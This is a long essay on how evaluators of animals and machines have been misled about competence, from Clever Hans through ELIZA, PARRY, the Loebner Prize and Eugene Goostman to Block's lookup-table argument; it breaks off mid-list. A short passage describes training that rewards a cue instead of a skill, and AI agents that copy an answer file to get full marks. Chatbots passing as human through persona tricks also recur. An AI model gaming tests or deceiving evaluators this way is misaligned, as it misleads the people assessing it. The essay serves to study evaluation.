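# Can broad competence be faked? How evaluators of machines have been misled, and what caught the error

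## Clever Hans and what counts as faking competence

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, read German and tell the time before audiences in Berlin. In the autumn of 1904, psychologists found that he could do none of these things. He got his answers by watching his questioners, who did not know they were helping him. Scientists still use his name, for other animals and for machines, when a test result looks like understanding but has another cause. People have made the same kind of mistake about computers since at least the 1960s, when users credited a simple chatbot called ELIZA with understanding them.

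Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, had spent about four years teaching Hans much as a schoolmaster teaches a child, with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the free show von Osten put on around noon each day in a courtyard in the north of the city. Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot, nodded for yes and shook his head for no. When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He gave the factors of 28, spelled words from a numbered table of letters, worked out calendar dates and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put Hans at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

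Many people suspected a circus trick, but the evidence seemed to be against it. Von Osten charged nothing, and experts in trick performances looked for signals and found none. The zoologist and explorer Schillings arrived as a sceptic in July 1904, but joined the believers after getting correct answers himself while von Osten was away. Von Osten put wrong answers down to stubbornness. The one test that would settle the matter was to use questioners who did not know the answers, but there was an excuse for failures there too. The horse supposedly sensed that the questioner did not know the answer and lost respect for him.

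### What the commission checked

Carl Stumpf, director of the Psychological Institute in Berlin, called publicly for an investigation. Thirteen men met on 11 and 12 September 1904, among them a circus manager, the director of the zoo, a physiologist, a veterinarian and a schoolteacher. They asked only whether anyone was intentionally helping the horse.

One member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes, and others his hands, while the circus manager, Paul Busch, watched his behaviour as a whole. In a second set of tests, someone else asked the questions while von Osten stood back to back with him, bent forward out of the horse's sight, and called out from time to time. Hans made very few errors. Then Schillings gave the horse a number and left, and von Osten, who did not know the number, came in and asked for a calculation with it. Hans did worse on this test, and in five trials he mostly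 tapped the original number instead of the answer. The members excused this too, because Schillings had twice told the horse by mistake to repeat the number. Pfungst later suggested that Hans may have been responding to somebody present who still had the number in mind.

The commission reported that it had found no tricks, and it also ruled out unintentional signs of any familiar kind. The second finding relied heavily on Busch, a professional trainer. The members reasoned that if he could not see a signal, it was not one that trainers use. Stumpf admits in his introduction to Pfungst's book that he could not believe a horse would perceive movements too small for Busch to see. He expected any involuntary cue to be something like a faint nasal whisper.

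The members took no position on whether Hans could think, and recommended further study. Much of the public nonetheless took the report as an endorsement. This misreading persists in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, where the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeats the claim that the 1904 study declared the horse's abilities genuine.

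### The experiments of autumn 1904

Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the next round of tests between 13 October and 29 November, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. He began by giving Hans problems to which nobody present knew the answer. A horse that could calculate would still answer correctly, so the test could have proved von Osten right.

To test Hans when the questioner did not know the answer, Pfungst showed him number cards that no person could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on fatigue or confusion.

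| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 right | 0 of 12 right |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |

Across all the tapping tests, Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% of the time when he did not. Pfungst attributed the correct answers in the second group to chance. When Hans's master, von Osten, asked about a card he had not seen, Hans tapped 14, though the card showed an 8. Once von Osten had seen the card, Hans tapped 8.

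Hans was therefore picking up something from the questioner, and Pfungst next tested which sense he was using. He fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans strained so hard to see round them that in some trials it was unclear whether he had seen the questioner, and Pfungst counted those separately. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 where he could not.

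Earlier trials with smaller blinders show how easily a control can fail. In more than a third of them, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, but von Osten counted all of these as trials without sight. By that count, Hans was right in about half the trials without sight, so vision seemed not to matter.

By then Pfungst had spotted the cue. A person who asks a horse to tap a number leans forward slightly to look at its hoof, and Hans took this as the signal to start. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner relaxed, his head rose with a tiny jerk, and Hans stopped. As one would expect with so small a movement, Hans did worse from farther away. He responded accurately up to three and a half metres away, got about a third of his answers right between four and four and a half metres, and got none right beyond that. Von Osten, who did most of the asking in the distance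 trials, thought they were a test of hearing.

To test whether the questioner's head moved before the horse stopped, two observers with stopwatches timed the questioner and the horse separately. When Schillings or Pfungst asked the questions, the head clearly moved first, and the horse reacted roughly 0.3 seconds later. Von Osten's movements were the smallest, and his first measurements were mixed; only the later ones mostly showed the head moving first. Stronger proof came from producing wrong answers on purpose. Pfungst asked for 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and got 20 taps. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, waited until 14 to move, and got 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. He could also make Hans tap faster by leaning further forward. People naturally leaned further when they wanted a large number, and admirers had taken the faster tapping as a sign that Hans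 knew the count would be long.

Finally, Pfungst played the horse in the laboratory. Twenty-five people stood beside him and thought of a number or a simple sum while he tapped with his hand and watched for the signal to stop. All but two made the same kind of head movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed they were doing it. Pfungst made the movement himself even when he was thinking only of the number.

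Von Osten was furious with the horse when it failed the first tests with blinders. By the next day he believed in it again, and he later forbade further experiments. Spectators kept coming, and many who now knew what movements to look for reported that there were none.

Animal behaviour researchers responded to the Hans case by building apparatus to keep the experimenter away from the animal, as *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* describes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that researchers who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s still recreated the Hans effect without knowing it, until a systematic analysis by one of them, Herbert Terrace, led funders to withdraw. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complained that papers without proper controls for cues were still getting through peer review. He had just reviewed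 one in which the same person prepared each trial, watched the animal choose and wrote down the result.

### Competence, performance and the two kinds of error

Performance is what a system did on a given test. Competence is the ability to produce right results across all the cases a claim covers, including unfamiliar ones. Hans performed very well on arithmetic tests but had no competence in arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965 and notes that a single success or failure does not show whether a system has a capacity.

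Hans used a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test but fails when someone removes an incidental feature of that test. His rule was to stop tapping when the questioner's head went up. The incidental feature was a visible questioner who knew the answer. In some trials Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answer, and in others he kept Hans from seeing the questioner. The rule failed in both cases.

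The courtyard sessions also lacked construct validity, meaning that they did not measure the ability they were said to measure. Von Osten's sums would have been a reasonable test for a child working alone at a desk, but they measured Hans's eyesight and attention when the questioner knew the answers. Mitchell raises a related problem with giving AI systems exams designed for people, which may be sound for humans but rest on assumptions that do not hold for a machine.

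Evaluators can credit an ability that is absent (a false positive) or miss one that is present (a false negative). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails through anxiety. It criticizes researchers who study language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, for worrying almost exclusively about false positives.

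Clever Hans's admirers credited the horse with arithmetic it couldn't do, while Stumpf underestimated its real ability, which was seeing small movements. Evaluators can also both overestimate and underestimate a single AI system. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave AI models puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. Accuracy alone overstated the models' ability to reason abstractly on puzzles presented as text and understated it on puzzles presented as images.

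### Four sources of a false impression

Hans got his answers from a cue that nobody had noticed. The commission missed it because it was looking for tricks, and an honest person could give the cue without knowing it. Evaluators can catch such cues by keeping the answer from anyone the subject could take a cue from.

People can also fake a machine's competence deliberately. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a chess-playing machine at the court in Vienna, a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes seated behind a cabinet. He opened the cabinet's doors to show clockwork, but a chess player hid inside on a sliding seat, followed the game by means of magnets under the board and worked the figure's arm with levers. The machine, which became known as the Mechanical Turk, toured Europe and America for decades and won most of its games. In 1827 two boys on a roof in Baltimore saw the operator climb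 out, and a newspaper printed the story, but few readers believed it. A thorough search of the machine can catch this kind of fraud.

A third source is a training process that rewards whatever scores well. It can produce a deception that nobody planned, even with nobody present. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) applies the Hans story to AI, arguing that a system may learn the cue that earns the reward and never learn the skill its trainers had in mind. It repeats the familiar story of a tank detector that had learned to recognise snow or trees, but acknowledges that the historical details are shaky. Researchers have documented shortcuts in other trained networks. Hans is partly an example of this too. Von Osten meant to reward arithmetic, but he gave Hans bread and carrots whenever the horse stopped at the right moment, which Hans could do just by watching the questioner.

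Lastly, a system may cheat, which here means reaching a task's goal by an out-of-scope or forbidden action, with or without intent to deceive. This has become a practical concern with AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or a browser over many steps. An agent that finds the answer file and copies it gets full marks. The evaluator can't detect this from the score and has to examine what the agent did.

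### Why breadth matters

One trick can be enough to fake a narrow skill, but broad competence is harder to fake because evaluators can ask questions for which nobody has prepared a trick. This argument goes back at least to Descartes. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), he accepted that a machine might produce particular utterances in response to particular stimuli, but denied that it could arrange words appropriately across the indefinitely varied circumstances that people cope with. He took that generality as evidence of reason.

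Hans is an awkward case for this argument because he seemed competent in a wide range of subjects, from fractions to harmony, by responding to a handful of bodily cues. The same cues worked for every subject because someone who knew the answer was always in view, so varying the subject did not expose the error.

Harder questions might have exposed Hans by drawing correct answers to things he had never learned. Stumpf regretted that von Osten never tried such a question, like the cube root of 729, where nine taps would have been very suspicious. Schillings did notice that Hans would answer even impossible questions, and this helped change his mind.

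The Turk poses a separate difficulty. Its hidden operator really could play chess, so he could respond to positions he had never seen. Testing the Turk with unfamiliar positions would have confirmed only that somebody or something in the cabinet was competent.

The hypothesis to be tested therefore applies only when nobody has prepared the system for the questions and it has no access to an informed person or a hidden source of answers. Under those conditions, the wider the range of questions it answers correctly, the harder it should be to explain the results by anything except competence. An imitator with enough separate tricks to cover the whole range would count against this hypothesis, as would evidence that the system was already familiar with questions that evaluators believed were new.

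## Chatbots and their judges, 1950 to 2014

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by typed conversation in which the questioner could raise any subject. Over the next six decades, simple programs persuaded psychiatrists, members of the public and at least one expert in robotics that they were dealing with a person, even though such an open test should be hard to pass with a few tricks. The programs had rules for rewriting sentences, a stock of ready-made replies and usually a role that excused bad answers.

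### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and must decide which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong "as often" as before. Later organisers mostly ran a simpler version, in which a judge converses with a person and a program and tries to tell them apart.

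Players in Turing's imitation game typed their answers, so the judge could not be influenced by looks or voices, and the questions could come from almost any field. In Turing's examples, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes half a minute to add 34957 to 70764. The answer is off by 100, presumably because a person might make the same mistake. Turing conceded that the game could be unfair to a machine that thought differently from people and was bad at imitating them. He did not think this mattered if engineers could build a machine that played well.

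Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. People have since turned this prediction into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges.

Turing was predicting how far engineers would get by about 2000, not setting such a rule. The sentence begins "I believe", and he went on to defend conjectures in science, provided readers can tell them from proved facts. His criterion comes at the start of the paper and has no percentage or time limit. It compares the machine with a human player, so the error rate that counts as a pass depends on how often interrogators confuse the man and the woman, which Turing did not estimate. Interrogators who can only guess are wrong half the time, so one who is right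 70% of the time is doing a good deal better than guessing.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

The first well-known program to hold typed conversations was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer and waited for the answer. ELIZA followed a replaceable set of rules, which Weizenbaum called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions.

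In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program in detail to dispel the impression it made. He wrote that once someone explains such a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away".

ELIZA read a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a list of keywords. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried held about 50. He ranked the keywords, and the highest-ranked one in the sentence usually decided the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. A reply based on "I" would be something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" often have somebody specific in mind, so he ranked it higher, and the program could ask the more perceptive question, "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

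Each keyword had its own decomposition rules, which were templates for cutting a sentence into pieces. Each template had reassembly rules for building a reply from the pieces. In Weizenbaum's example, "It seems that you hate me", the program finds the keyword "you" and tries a template listed under it: any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The sentence fits, so the program cuts it into four pieces.

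| Piece of the sentence | What the program does with it |
|---|---|
| It seems that | Drops it |
| you | Changes it to "I" |
| hate | Copies it unchanged |
| me | Changes it to "you" |

It then puts a stock phrase in front, and the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The program never uses the meaning of "hate", and it would handle a nonsense word in the same place just as smoothly. If the user had typed only "It seems that you hate", this template would have failed because it requires a "me", and the program would have tried the other templates under "you". The last of them fits any sentence containing "you".

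When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a remark that would suit almost anything or reused something the user had typed earlier. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later, talking about her father, she types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA then printed a question about whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and reused her earlier sentence, though the reply reads like a therapist making a connection.

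### Why people believed it

Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for asking. The patient still feels understood and credits the listener with knowledge and insight the listener may not have. Weizenbaum called this attributed knowledge and insight "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Hans's questioners had unknowingly supplied his answers in much the same way.

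The strength of some users' reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. He reported that some were very hard to convince that it was not human. Others wanted to be alone with it, hence the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. When Weizenbaum told his secretary that he could read the logs of all the conversations, she was outraged by the invasion of her privacy. These are anecdotes, and Weizenbaum did not count how many users believed ELIZA was human. Wanting privacy also does not show that a user believed this, because a person can confide in a program, and mind who reads the conversation, while knowing it is a program.

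*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what they read in a conversation with a machine, and never meant to build a chatbot. His interest in the illusion went back at least to his 1962 magazine article on how to make a computer "appear" intelligent, which described a simple program for the board game gomoku that seemed to play spontaneously. A follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), held that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines.

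Few people ever used Weizenbaum's original ELIZA. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers mostly came across a copy in the programming language Lisp, which spread over an early computer network. Hobbyists typed in a 1977 magazine version a couple of pages long. Weizenbaum's own code lay among his papers until 2021. Lane and colleagues got it running again in December 2024, after filling in missing functions and correcting a one-character error.

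### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, had the more ambitious aim of modeling paranoia. By 1971 his group had a program, which became known as PARRY, that answered an interviewer as a paranoid patient might and, unlike ELIZA, had something like a mood.

PARRY searched each sentence for words and phrases that marked it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and then adjusted three numbers standing for fear, anger and mistrust. A physical threat, such as a mention of electric shocks, raised fear. An insult, which could be a question about the patient's sex life, raised anger. The program calculated mistrust from the other two, and it rose with them. All three dropped after a friendly or neutral remark.

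PARRY chose its reply according to its levels of anger, fear and mistrust, the type of remark and the topics so far. If the interviewer typed "You are mentally ill" when anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, PARRY would pick a line from a list of hostile counterattacks, such as "Do you know what you are doing?" Colby's group had written all the lines beforehand. If PARRY recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or brought up a new one. It could talk about crooked gambling at a racetrack, and a "strong" version was programmed with a delusion about the Mafia.

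In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had eight psychiatrists each use a teletype to interview a hospital patient and a version of PARRY, a program that simulated paranoia. They told the psychiatrists they would be interviewing patients and did not mention a program. A team member corrected the spelling in the psychiatrists' messages before PARRY received them. The interviewers rated how paranoid each reply was, and 33 other psychiatrists did the same from transcripts. Of the 41 judges, 20 found the patient more paranoid overall, 15 found the program more paranoid and 6 rated them equal.

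The interviewers' recorded comments show how experts mistook faults in the software for symptoms. PARRY asked one psychiatrist about the underworld, and the psychiatrist typed "How do you mean?" The program answered "Shouldn't I be?", which does not follow. The psychiatrist commented only that the question had not worked too well. When the next reply was also evasive, the psychiatrist called it "evasiveness about my evasiveness" and common in paranoia. Earlier versions had also given irrelevant replies, and three clinicians had diagnosed brain damage, which Colby and colleagues traced to the program's poor handling of language.

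In a second experiment, the judges knew a program was involved. For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...?* (1972), Colby and Hilf mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They sent the same material to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery to see whether people who knew computers would do better. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

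Both results are close to chance, but 41 answers are also compatible with a true success rate from about 36 to 66%. The program benefited more from the test's design than from the small sample. The psychiatrists who asked the questions did not know that one of the patients was a program, because the researchers wanted to avoid "irrelevant questions", and the judges who did know could not ask anything. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that in an ideal test the experts would conduct the interviews themselves, and that their program would fail such a test.

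The choice of illness also helped PARRY, since psychiatrists expect paranoid patients to be evasive and to change the subject. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) retells the parody Weizenbaum wrote in response. He announced a model of infantile autism that ran on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached and imitated a patient by not responding at all. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, used the name "PARRY's finesse" for the general trick of giving a program a character from whom people expect bad answers.

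Programs have fooled people by playing other characters too. In 1989 a program called MGonz kept a student arguing for 90 minutes by being foul-mouthed and hostile, according to David Auerbach in Slate. Unlike a judge in Turing's game, the student had no warning that the other party might be a program.

### The Loebner Prize

The first public contest modelled on Turing's game took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, put up the prize. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett headed the committee, which included Weizenbaum. Shieber was a referee and wrote the fullest account of the contest.

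The committee knew that no program at the time could pass an unrestricted test, so it made the test easier. Each participant, human or program, had a single topic, and the judges had to stick to it and talk as they naturally would with another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee found the judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science. On the day, faulty equipment reduced the four human participants to two, and the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to suit the press.

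Ten judges ranked the two people and six programs from least to most human, and drew a line where they thought the programs ended and the people began. On average, both people ranked above all the programs, but five judges placed the winning program on the human side of the line. Judges made the same mistake three more times with other programs, twice with an entry by Colby about troubled relationships and once with a simulated seven-year-old.

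Joseph Weintraub had entered the winning program under the topic "whimsical conversation". It worked much like ELIZA, and often badly. When a judge complained that it was making things difficult and added "aren't you?", it swapped the pronouns and replied "aren't i?" But whimsical conversation doesn't have to make sense, so such failures fitted the topic, and now and then a reply happened to be apt. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win.

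Judges also mistook humans for computers. Three of them thought Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a computer. At least one of the three believed no human would know that much about him.

Shieber suspected that the loss of two human participants had caused some of the errors. The judges had been told to expect at least two people, and exactly two remained, so any judge who mistook a person for a program had to mistake a program for a person to reach that number. Epstein replied that this could explain two cases at most, and that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above one or both of the people.

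### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's case

Shieber objected mainly to the contest itself. Turing had chosen conversation because it can cover any subject, but the committee had limited the topic. The limit didn't make the task well defined either. Before the event, the referees spent time working out what a judge could ask about a topic such as Washington, DC. It seemed natural to ask whether the city had any zoos, but odd to ask whether it had any dogs. Asking whether there were many marmosets in Washington seemed like a trick question, though asking whether there were many in the Washington zoo seemed acceptable.

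Shieber also thought that the prize came too early to encourage useful work. He contrasted it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which was founded in 1959, when the underlying science already existed, and won in 1977. If somebody had offered an annual prize for flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, he wrote, the first winner would have had springs on his shoes, and later entrants would have built bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers would have reported little progress. Epstein had said something close to this about conversation programs since ELIZA. Shieber answered that the important research was going on elsewhere, and that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks" such as dodging questions and inserting random typing errors.

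The philosopher Ned Block, known for imagining a machine that answers from a lookup table, refereed in the judges' room. He considered even Turing's full test inadequate because it depends on the ability to fool people.

*Why a Loebner Prize* argued that people had discussed Turing's test for decades without setting up a contest where a successful program could prove itself. Loebner thought running one would raise new practical questions about the test. He insisted on awarding a prize every year so that entrants could plan ahead, and he expected the weakness of the early winners to encourage others to enter. On the springs, he replied that a serious effort to fly with them might have taught engineers about stress and strain sooner, and spared Mozart the soreness he complained of after a coach journey in 1781. Dennett expected the contest to teach little about artificial intelligence for a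 long time, but thought it would teach something about social psychology.

Dennett's expectation held up better than Loebner's hope of advancing the field. The contest did show, year after year, what makes people think they are talking to a person. Jason Hutchens, who created the 1996 winner, later wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating", quoted in the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, offered a mock prize for getting the contest revoked (Salon, 2003). Dennett later called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008).

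The organisers dropped the topic restriction in the late 1990s. Loebner (2003) called it a "horrible rule" and asked how the contest now differed from the exercise Turing had described. His question was a fair reply to part of Shieber's criticism, but open conversation did not end the role-playing. The 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*.

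In 2008 a program named Elbot fooled 3 of 12 judges. Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?* treats this as the closest any program had come to the 30% in Turing's forecast. Fooling one more judge would have put Elbot above 30%, but with only 12 judges, each one's opinion moves the score by about eight percentage points. Loebner had reserved $100,000 for a program that passed a full test, and *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) notes that nobody had won the contest's main prize in the 25 years since it began.

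### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test. Vladimir Veselov and his team had written the program, Eugene Goostman, which simulated a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine.

Warwick and his colleague Huma Shah had held the tests over two days at the Royal Society in London. Each of the thirty judges had five sessions, one with each of five programs. In every session the judge typed to a program and a person at the same time on a split screen, for five minutes in all. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine. They could raise any subject, and afterwards they marked each side as human, machine or unsure. Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Can machines think?* that ten judges (33%) failed to identify Eugene as a machine. Elbot came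 second with 27%, and Cleverbot came last with 7%. Nine judges would have made exactly 30%, so Eugene cleared the supposed pass mark by one judge.

The headline figure combines different verdicts. Warwick and Shah print all ten conversations and what each judge decided, which gives the following count.

| Verdict on Eugene | Called the person human | Called the person a machine | Unsure about the person |
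|---|---|---|---|
| Human (6 judges) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsure (4 judges) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Six judges thought that Eugene was human, and four could not decide. In Turing's game, the interrogator has to say which player is which. Only two of the thirty judges took Eugene for the human and the human for the machine. Two others were sure that the person was human but unsure about Eugene, so they would presumably have chosen correctly if forced to.

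One of the two judges who reversed the pair asked Eugene what it had eaten for breakfast. Eugene replied that she was giving it "the third degree" and asked about her work. When she said she was an actress and writer, it offered to read her books "if they ain't too tedious". She called this rude, and Eugene replied, "Calm down, please." Meanwhile, the woman on the other side of the screen described her disappointing school exams. The judge decided that the woman was a machine and that Eugene was a human whose first language was not English.

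The other judge told Eugene, "I live in a prison of abstractions." Eugene answered, "Tell me more about Prison. I like to learn about different places!" The reply attaches one word from the judge's sentence to a stock phrase, much as ELIZA would have done. The judge took Eugene for a foreign teenager and the man on the other side for a machine. Warwick and Shah found Eugene's answers in this conversation "much more to the point" than the man's.

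Across the ten conversations, judges took three of the people for machines. When a judge asked one of them how many left hands she had, she joked that she had the same number as right hands. The judge gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation. Warwick and Shah call mistaking a person for a machine the confederate effect, and observe that judges tend to associate humour with machines. Colby and colleagues had noticed in 1971 that, in informal trials, ordinary judges could not tell a person who joked around from a program with a limited grasp of language.

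The persona seems to have helped, though perhaps less than the press coverage suggested. Eugene gave its age in only one of the ten conversations. But four of the six judges who thought it was human took it for a non-native speaker, which would excuse odd phrasing and missed points.

### The defence and the critics

Warwick and Shah argued that they had followed Turing's own words. He had written of five minutes and an average interrogator, so they set a five-minute limit, recruited a wide variety of people, and did not restrict the topics. They considered their count strict because it left out judges who identified Eugene correctly but were wrong or unsure about the person. Including those judges would have raised the score to 43%. They also considered it fair to dodge a question or change the subject, since people, especially politicians, do it all the time. A reply in the test has to be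 the sort that a person might give, but it need not be true or even responsive. They also cited a later remark of Turing's, that a machine should fool "a considerable portion of a jury" who are not experts on machines.

This remark best supports their reading, because in it Turing described passing as fooling some fraction of lay judges, though he did not say what fraction. The 30% still comes from the forecast, and Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) repeats it as the barrier a machine has to break. Warwick and Shah were more careful about what the result meant. They said one could argue from it that the program thinks, but could also object to drawing that conclusion from a brief conversation.

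Critics pointed out that two-thirds of the judges had identified Eugene correctly, which is a long way from being unable to tell. They also objected to the time limit. Five minutes shared between two conversations, with delays in the system, left room for very few questions. The published transcripts bear this out: the ten judges sent Eugene between four and nine messages each, and in eight cases no more than six. (In 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 did at least as well as people in five-minute tests.)

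Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the judges, asked in Communications of the ACM whether a program should be allowed to pose as a 13-year-old, and dismissed the methods as "simple tricks". Slate's Auerbach instead blamed Turing's test itself. He did not think the organisers had travestied it, because all it requires is convincing judges.

Auerbach used a transcript from a 2012 contest with an earlier version of Eugene to work out how the program probably operated. A question containing "favourite" got the answer "It's hard to decide". A mention of the weather set off a prepared joke about meteorologists. When the judge asked about "foottball", Eugene gave a vague reply, but when the judge spelled the word correctly, it said that it sometimes played sports on the computer. After most answers it asked its own question, which used up time and steered the judge towards subjects it had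 prepared lines for.

### What gave the programs away

None of the ten judges who failed to identify Eugene as a machine had asked it a plain factual question. In June 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it several. When he asked which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, Eugene said it could not make a choice right now. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" He later asked how many legs an ant has and got the same answer.

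Warwick and Shah warn that factual questions can mislead judges, who tend to overestimate what everybody knows and may mistake an ignorant person for a machine. Clay's judges made the opposite error and underestimated what a person might know about Shakespeare. Questions about camels and shoeboxes largely avoid the problem.

The Loebner organisers eventually chose their finalists with questions of this sort. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) gives the answers of eleven programs to twenty questions, each worth up to two points. The best program scored 27 out of 40. Eight of the eleven correctly gave the number of letters in "abracadabra", a question their programmers could have prepared for. None could give the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 90 and 30 degrees, and one program, Mitsuku, replied that Earth is the third planet.

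These programs also handled follow-up questions poorly because they kept track of very little. The writer Brian Christian recalls in Smithsonian magazine that a chatbot told him it was happily married and later said it was still looking for love. Mols identified one program in 2014 by following up on its answer. It had said it would have to get back to him about the situation in Ukraine, so he suggested an email. The program gave a long reply, too fast for a human typist, saying that its "makers" did not let it send emails by itself.

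One of the judges Eugene fooled was a robotics expert who knew how chatbots talk. The judge asked Eugene how heavy it was, and Eugene answered with a story about a grandfather's advice never to volunteer information. The judge then asked about gender and never came back to the weight.

The transcripts, published a year after the announcement, show that Eugene repeated itself across conversations. No single judge could have noticed this, because each met Eugene only once. Eugene asked where the judge was from in all ten conversations, using only three wordings. One of them, "Where do you came from, by the way?", appears in four conversations with the same grammatical mistake, and also in Auerbach's transcript from 2012. Warwick and Shah thought that occasional errors made the program more believable, and they probably did to a judge who saw the mistake once. Eugene also said "Calm down, please"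 twice, the second time in reply to a judge who had typed only "greeting!" The exclamation mark may have triggered it.

Knowing the tricks helped judges only if they could use the knowledge. Colby's computer scientists knew what programs were like, but they had to work from other people's interviews. In 1991, according to Shieber, computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people, but the committee had picked judges without that background. At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type in gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rule against trickery and guile forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade.

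## Could a machine pass every test without the competence? The arguments, 1980 to 2011

Eugene Goostman and its predecessors did badly when judges asked plain questions the programmers had not prepared for. Judges could not expose a machine this way if it had a good reply stored for every possible question. Since about 1980, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether such a machine would be intelligent and whether anyone could build one.

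### Block's table

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine of this kind. Block wanted to refute behaviourism about intelligence, the view that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it behaves or could behave, not on what goes on inside it. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

Block began by improving the view he was attacking. Turing's test depends on human judges, and Block thought that programs like ELIZA fool them too easily, but that they might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. He therefore removed the judges and defined intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Giving sensible replies by luck does not count, because the system must also be able to answer questions that nobody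 happens to ask.

His argument against this version has four steps:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words.
2. A large and clever team with enough time and money could list all the conversations in which one party's replies make sense. The team might base the replies on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
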